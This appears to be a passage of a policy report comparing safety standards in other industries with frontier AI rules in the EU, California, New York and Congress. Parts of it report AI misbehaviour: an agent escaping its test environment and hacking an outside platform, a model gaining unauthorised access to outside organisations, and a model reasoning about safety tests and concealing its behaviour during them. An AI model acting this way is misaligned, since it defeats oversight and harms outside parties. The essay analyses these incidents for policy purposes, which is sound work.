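IIHS then began to rate the passenger's side. In 2017, 10 of the 13 midsize cars in the first official group earned good ratings. Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the earlier study, told The Truth About Cars (*IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017) that some manufacturers "were paying attention" to the 2016 results and had improved their passenger airbags. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, according to FenderBender (2018), and a car needed at least an acceptable rating to win the institute's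 top award. The change was large and fast, although the figures don't measure it exactly because the groups contained different models.

IIHS could have reduced the problem by choosing the side at random for each test from the start. Manufacturers would then have had a reason to strengthen both sides, though they would probably have improved fewer models in the first few years.

### Meeting the aim another way

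A detailed standard can waste a leading firm's effort if the firm has to keep a listed control alongside a better one of its own. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, released in March 2022, includes a "customised approach" meant to avoid this. Most requirements now have a stated objective, which a firm can meet instead of the requirement itself. For example, a retailer whose software checks its firewall rules every hour might ask to use that in place of a review every six months.

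The retailer has to describe its control, analyse the risks and test that the control works. The PCI Security Standards Council requires it to show that the control protects at least as well as the original requirement would. The assessor then designs tests for that control. An assessor who helped to design the control can't assess it, according to SureCloud's *PCI DSS v4.0*. These rules make it harder for a firm to use the option as an excuse, but they also make the option expensive. According to Schellman's *Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach*, firms that assess themselves can't use the option, which excludes most small merchants.

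Accepting equivalent controls should reduce displacement at strong firms, since they no longer have to maintain a weaker control just for the auditor. But it gives them little reason to improve further, because a control that only matches the standard also passes. A firm could also write a lenient risk analysis to justify a cheaper control, and an assessor who wants to keep the client might accept it.

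### Expiry dates

When a standard has an expiry date, its writers have to decide whether it is still good enough. When version 4.0 of PCI DSS came out, the previous version remained valid for two more years. Some of the new requirements became compulsory only on 31 March 2025, according to BDO, an accounting firm. Firms had time to prepare, but they eventually had to move to the new version. LEED buildings, by contrast, keep their certification level when the scheme tightens, so a tenant who looks only at the badge can't tell an old Gold building from one that met stricter rules.

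The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens if nobody agrees on a replacement. If the standard lapses, firms that dislike it gain by stalling. If it stays in force, the date has no effect. If a stricter version takes over automatically, firms no longer gain by stalling, but officials have to be confident that firms can comply. Frequent changes also take up staff time, as Verizon suspected when firms were preparing for PCI DSS 4.0.

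The designs can be combined, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Design | What it helps prevent | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Target based on the best product | Long negotiations over an easy target | Leaders holding back before officials set the target |
| Limit based on an average of the best performers | One firm controlling the limit | Lenient calculations, and delay by a whole industry |
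| Several tiers | Strong firms having nothing to aim for | Clustering just above each cut-off, and firms settling for a lower tier |
| New tests | Firms relying on a test that nearly everyone passes | Improvements only where the new test looks |
| Meeting an objective by other means | Strong firms keeping a weaker control for the auditor | Generous risk analyses and more paperwork |
| Expiry date | An outdated standard continuing unnoticed | Stalling before the deadline, and staff time lost to each change |

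## What do current rules require of frontier AI developers?

The newest rules for AI developers build on policies that the leading companies had already adopted. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on how it would assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did the same. The EU and California now expect the largest developers to have such a policy, known as a frontier safety framework, and New York will from January 2027. None of these rules sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Developers mostly set their own limits, and the rules differ in how closely anyone checks them.

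### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It leaves the details to a code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must still comply and show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list of signatories.

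The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the procedure. Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the risks it could pose. These always include loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatory tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether each risk is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must hold the model back or add protections, then assess it again. It also reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

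Under the code, each developer decides what "acceptable" means. It must define measurable tiers of capability, describe the protections each tier needs, allow a safety margin and justify its choices. Two signatories could still set different thresholds for adding safeguards. One might add them once a model can help a biology student make a known pathogen, and another only once it can help an expert design a new one. The AI Office could challenge the second company's justification, but the code sets no fixed threshold for it to enforce.

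Parts of the chapter ask for much more than a typical minimum, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "a minimum standard of practice". The chapter defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models currently accept as best, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A signatory's framework and model tests must be at least state of the art. If one company finds a better way to uncover a model's dangerous skills, its rivals can't defend an older test by saying that everyone uses it, as the tug owner tried to do in the *Hooper* case. The AI Office generally receives companies' reports unredacted, so it can learn about methods that they keep from one another.

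The wording is less strict for safety measures, which need only be "appropriate". That can mean best practice, although the chapter's introduction includes an expectation that developers will often need the state of the art. A company could therefore comply while measuring a danger to a higher standard than it meets in reducing it.

The security rules come closest to setting a fixed level of protection. They protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Signatories must plan for malicious insiders and for outside criminals roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, €1 million and existing attack tools. The chapter lists measures such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and a register of every copy of the weights. Signatories can replace a listed measure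 with an alternative that achieves the same objective, much as PCI DSS now allows. They must also plan for any other attackers they expect, which might include foreign governments, but the chapter doesn't set a level of protection against them.

A model is exempt from all of these security requirements if it is less capable than some model that anyone can already download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little, but it means that a developer may no longer have to protect an older model once another company makes a better one available for download.

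Signatories must also have independent outsiders test a model before release. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The chapter gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. Evaluators must have no financial dependence on the developer, but the chapter doesn't specify whether an ordinary fee creates such dependence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on the subject.

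### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These powers make the code harder to ignore than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

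The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

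Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The code is clearer, since signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Checking the answers will take expert staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to have 100 people. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 when the new powers arrived (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk describes an open letter in which three non-profit groups and several politicians and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to verify them. The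 Gujarat trial suggests this request is sensible.

The drafters also asked the Commission to review the code regularly, such as every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. Between reviews, the state-of-the-art wording can tighten what signatories must do, but only if the AI Office keeps track of the best methods, and the drafters worried that no one was responsible for doing so.

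### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", and it was much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, implement and publish a framework, according to a digest of the bill on CalMatters' website.

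SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. It doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these. A company can comply by describing either monthly tests by outside experts or a single internal test, as long as the description is true and the company follows its own policies. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved.

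Under the law, a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company wary of penalties could promise less in its framework, as companies can under SOC 2. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law, signed in March 2026, "closely tracks" California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now identifies the largest developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison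 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

New York's law differs most in who will enforce it. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the requirements could become stricter without another vote by the legislature. In California, officials review the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. New York will also require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

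Because all these rules use computing thresholds, which developers they cover depends on how efficiently companies train their models. The EU presumes that its strictest rules apply above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure. The code's drafters feared that this would soon cover hundreds of models, though they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. California's higher threshold risks covering too few, since a developer that finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with less computing could fall outside the law.

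### ISO/IEC 42001 and the standards to come

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO 27001, the information security standard. It requires an organisation to have a process for managing AI, but lets the organisation choose the scope and controls. A recruitment firm that uses AI to sort applications can get the same certificate as a frontier AI developer.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities a developer must test for or what level of security model weights need. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard, but a customer would still need the company's safety framework and test results to learn whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

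A European standard may eventually replace the EU code. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the code until European standards bodies publish a standard covering the same duties. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, which is stronger protection than the code offers. So far the standards bodies have concentrated on the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. In October 2025 they invited comment on a draft quality-management standard for those uses, and some of the rules it supports have been postponed until December 2027.

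### Proposals in Congress

The federal government has no comparable law, but members of Congress proposed several in 2026. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits among the bill's main requirements. The duties increase with the developer's size.

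Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. The maximum for a 30-day violation would be $7.5 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The most disputed proposal came from a developer, Anthropic, which had confidentially circulated a draft bill in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers and their models regularly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

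*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluation, but Anthropic's draft doesn't license evaluators or set standards for them, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The SOC 2 market gives that prediction some support. The draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

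To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The court would weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and AI systems that automate AI research.

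Both bills would override California's and New York's frontier AI laws and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. This would be ceiling pre-emption, since states couldn't demand more than federal law does. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If the federal requirements were weak and came with no power to update them, only Congress could raise the minimum.

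Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft bill. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough". In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the company wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating developers' ability to shut down a model. He also defended court review as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar for blocking a model mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz thinks these changes miss the main problem, which is that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company, and a catastrophic mistake might be impossible to undo.

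None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

### How far practice varies

Developers' safety practices varied widely in 2025, before most of these rules applied or anyone could enforce them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025 it found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or D-minus. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive developer may do more than its grade suggests.

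Individual releases differ in similar ways. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. Two months later, xAI released Grok 4 and didn't publish any safety test results until the following month. xAI may have run the tests before the release, but outsiders couldn't check.

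Anthropic designed Claude Opus 4's new security protections to stop criminal groups, but not foreign governments or certain sophisticated insiders. The EU code now requires signatories to plan for insiders. Google DeepMind's framework recommends much stronger security, aimed at leading state hackers, for a future model that could fully automate AI research. That recommendation doesn't show how well the company protected its weights at the time. Meta and DeepSeek, by contrast, have published their models' weights for anyone to download. This lets independent researchers study the models, but the developer can't take the weights back if someone finds a serious danger.

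Outside testers' access also varied. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let the non-profit evaluator METR examine the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 without reporting any outside test for dangerous capabilities. Researchers could download and test the model, but only once it was public.

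In the table, an asterisk marks a practice that no current rule specifically requires.

| Matter | EU code, for signatories | California, and New York from 2027 | Stronger practice in 2025 | Weaker practice in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | State-of-the-art tests covering four named risks | A published summary of the developer's own assessments | Anthropic added protections when its tests couldn't rule out a danger | xAI released Grok 4 with no published safety results |
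| Security of weights | Protection against skilled criminals and insiders | A published description of the developer's practices | Google DeepMind planned for defences against leading state hackers* | Meta and DeepSeek published weights, which ended their control over copies |
| Outside evaluators | Independent tests before release, with exceptions | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part | OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5's reasoning before release | DeepSeek reported no outside tests for R1 |

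American law currently requires developers only to disclose their practices, not to adopt any of the stronger ones in the table. Even the EU code lets a developer choose its own evaluator, and no rule sets a common level of danger at which every company must stop.

A strong framework doesn't guarantee safe practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best grades in December 2025, and models from both companies broke into outside organisations the following summer. Companies that test and report more will also have more incidents on record, so these break-ins aren't good evidence that the two were less careful than their rivals. But the break-ins do mean that a regulator needs to examine how well a developer contains its models during testing, as well as what it promises in its framework.

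## Would codified AI safety practice lift laggards or cap leaders?

Current rules let frontier developers set most of their own safety limits. If the law required specific tests and safeguards instead, the developers that do least would have to improve, but those that do most might do only what the law requires. No country has tried this yet, so the best evidence comes from other industries and from what Anthropic and OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026.

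### Why voluntary promises may not hold

If a developer tests each new model for two months longer than its rivals do, its customers can use a more capable model from someone else in the meantime, and some won't come back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns of a commercial "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI more acute. A law that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful.

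*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined such a law in November. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside each company. It would also limit how fast developers can use AI to build better AI, and slow frontier progress overall. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that under the plan, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

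Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy not to train or release a model without the safeguards the policy required. In February 2026 the company adopted a new version that separates what Anthropic will do alone from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. In September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December.

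David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks safety is up to the developers. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". His position would be stronger if developers bore the full cost of their mistakes, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, and it could easily exceed what any company could pay.

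### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some safety policies depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that weakening its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Under Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

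The reasoning is that once one company has made a dangerous capability widely available, a second company's safeguards prevent little extra harm. But this also means that a careless developer can lead a careful one to weaken its safeguards, so a minimum standard might strengthen safeguards at both.

A hypothetical leader would choose a safeguard level of 8 if it had no rivals, but it won't go more than 3 levels above its weakest rival. If that rival is at 2, the leader stops at 5. A legal minimum of 4 would raise the rival to 4 and the leader to 7. Even if the law also made the leader complacent and lowered its own preference from 8 to 6, the leader would end up at 6, still above 5. The law would create a compliance ceiling only if that preference fell below 5.

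Payment security has no obvious equivalent, since a supermarket doesn't weaken its card security because a competitor's is worse. But the example exaggerates the link, because OpenAI's clause permits it to relax its safeguards and doesn't oblige it to tighten them when a rival improves. A minimum standard would also have to cover any rival whose release could trigger the clause, and an American law might not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

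### Why written rules could hold back leaders

A law that prescribes tests must rely on methods that are still unsettled. When METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on a standard set of software tasks, the result depended heavily on METR's choices of method. If a legal threshold used that measurement, the same model could pass or fail depending on who ran the test.

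Developers can also train towards a test once they know what it contains, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crashed. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell such tests from real use. Callahan (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations* that three evaluators found evidence that GPT-5.6 reasons about safety tests and conceals its behaviour during them, and that the American government cleared the model anyway. A test would be easier for a model to recognise if a law described it in detail and it stayed the same for years.

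Legislatures also work slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The draft bill that Roll Call described in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). If that pace continued, those three years would bring about six years of progress at the old rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3, which would make it about four years or nine. At any of these rates, a list of tests written at the start of the three years would probably be obsolete before they ended.

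An obsolete test would do more harm if it took up the time of people who could be designing a better one. The banks that postponed security projects to deal with examiners' findings had this problem. AI developers may be more vulnerable because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model. No published study seems to have measured how these specialists divide their time between required tests and new research.

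*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as practice matures. This should reduce the risk of locking a bad method into law. But it depends on regulators who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one, and they are scarce. Without them, a careless developer can do less under a broad principle than a crude but specific rule would require.

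### Who would write the rules?

The leading companies know most about frontier AI, so lawmakers will probably rely on them for advice. Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and similar duties are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses that customise small models can't.

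Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $5 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. Lawmakers can avoid much of this disparity by exempting small companies. California's heavier duties begin at annual revenue of $500 million, where the same cost would be 1%. But an exemption leaves a gap, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

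Sacks's complaint is about competition, and a rule could ruin a start-up without capping the leaders' safety. A ceiling is more likely if a leading company persuades lawmakers to adopt its current practice as the legal standard. The company would already comply, its rivals would have to catch up, and it might face less pressure to improve. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the leading AI companies don't need to capture the rules because they are writing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

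Anthropic's proposals partly support this worry. Its October draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and would have overridden state laws. Those provisions are better evidence of self-serving rules than the costs Sacks objects to. The November plan is stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, but considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that required every developer to match that practice would still set the minimum too low.

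### Would extra safety still pay?

In the threshold model, a leader drops to the minimum standard only if its reward for exceeding that standard falls. Amodei claims that Anthropic's reward for safety includes a substantial advantage in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he is describing his own strategy. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

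If this reward is real, a law probably wouldn't remove much of it. A safety researcher choosing between two employers can learn a lot about both, and is unlikely to treat a certificate as proof that they are equally careful. Existing staff also put pressure on the companies. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

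If governments certified AI developers, a bank that now studies a developer's test results before buying might check only for the certificate. There is little evidence on how many customers study such results, so it is hard to say how much a developer would lose.

Liability could also keep the reward for extra safety high. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying, "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, and that strict European liability rules begin on 9 December 2026. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. None of these proposals resembles Ohio's defence for firms that follow a security framework,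 so a developer would still have a financial reason to exceed the minimum. That reason would be weaker for disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

### What the evaluators inside Anthropic found

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun getting employee-like access to the company. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove some kinds of confidential information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Five months earlier, METR had needed OpenAI's approval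 to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

American law doesn't require this kind of access, and the EU code calls for less. The leaders were therefore still adding practices that went beyond the rules after California's law took effect and European enforcement began. This is only weak evidence against a compliance ceiling, because current rules set few fixed levels at which a company could stop. The previous summer's break-ins and the prospect of stricter laws also gave both companies reasons to act.

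METR's first assessment under the new access covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as customers have to trust the auditor behind an ISO 27001 certificate.

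The access did produce a disagreement that the public would otherwise have missed. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

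Nobody has shown that Anthropic distorted its estimate. But the company chose the threshold, took the measurement and wrote the public summary, and an outsider could question the result only by reading the private version. This is a good argument for requiring every frontier developer to give outsiders that access, including developers that would never volunteer it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI developers. But its willingness to disagree in public suggests that Gyges goes too far, at least about its independence. The point about authority is stronger. METR charges no fee, which removes one source of pressure, but Anthropic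 still chose its evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system, and decides what the public can read. A law could give both decisions to a regulator.

### Could anyone detect a ceiling?

An unsigned wiki page, *Evals & Red-teaming*, counts twelve major companies that publish frontier safety policies. That is far too few to detect bunching reliably. Even without a law, if each company had a 20% chance of being near what would be the legal minimum, five or more would be there about 7% of the time. LEED researchers had thousands of buildings and a common points scale, whereas AI developers describe their safeguards in different terms and keep some safeguards secret.

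Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group. The same few companies sell in both Europe and America, so a strict rule in one place can change what they do everywhere. Developers that refuse to sign a code may differ from those that sign in many other ways. Researchers could more practically record what each developer does before a law takes effect, including tests that the law won't require, and see what it later drops. Embedded evaluators could keep that record, since they would know about cancelled projects that outsiders don't.

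The comparison with hospitals also fails because the most capable AI developers may pose the greatest danger even if they are the most careful. Each hospital mainly puts its own patients' records at risk, so improving many weak hospitals can outweigh a small loss at a few strong ones. Suppose a leading AI developer's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and a laggard's weaker models carry a 0.2% chance. A law that halves the laggard's risk removes 0.1 percentage points. If the same law prompts the leader to relax and the leader's risk rises by a fifth, that adds 0.2 points, so overall risk rises. The result reverses if the careless laggard catches up in capability and its risk reaches 2%, because halving that risk removes a full percentage point.

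Payment security also had past thefts to learn from, and the designers of Cyber Essentials had real attacks to study. Nobody can choose safeguards against an AI takeover that way, and waiting for enough cases to study would defeat the purpose.

### Which practices to fix in law

A fixed minimum works best for practices that outsiders can easily check, that won't soon become obsolete, and that don't displace something better.

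| Practice | Better rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents by a deadline | Fixed minimum | A regulator can check the date, and late reports help nobody |
| Publishing a summary of test results with each release | Fixed minimum | It lets outsiders compare developers without prescribing the tests |
| Encrypting model weights and using multi-factor authentication | Fixed minimum | These block common attacks, and stronger security still needs them |
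| Keeping hacking tests off the live internet unless a regulator agrees | Fixed minimum | A mistake can harm outside organisations |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Moving duty | Methods change, and developers can train towards a fixed test |
| Choosing safeguards for a new model | Moving duty | The right protection depends on what the model can do |
| Protecting weights from foreign governments | Moving duty | Skilled attackers adapt to known defences |

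The practices marked as fixed minimums are unlikely to become a ceiling because most careful developers already do them or could start cheaply. They could still take up staff time if several governments demanded different forms and deadlines for the same incident, so governments should agree on one set of requirements.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would need both kinds of rule. Officials could easily check that a company had waited, but the company could waste the time, or treat 60 days as enough when its own staff wanted 120. A law could set a minimum wait and forbid the company to end the wait while serious safety questions remained open. The law would need to define a new model clearly, or developers could avoid the wait by calling each new model an update.

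The law can guarantee independent evaluators the right to see unreleased models and the freedom to publish, and ban them from owning shares in the developer. But it should let them choose their tests and keep some secret until they have run them. A developer that doesn't know the next test has more reason to make its model safe in general.

For practices that need a duty that can change over time, Congress already has one possible model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. A duty of care can become stricter as the best developers improve, if courts and regulators learn what those developers do. Embedded evaluators could tell them if the law let a regulator read the unredacted reports. But the draft would also override state AI laws, so no state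 could demand more if federal officials fell behind.
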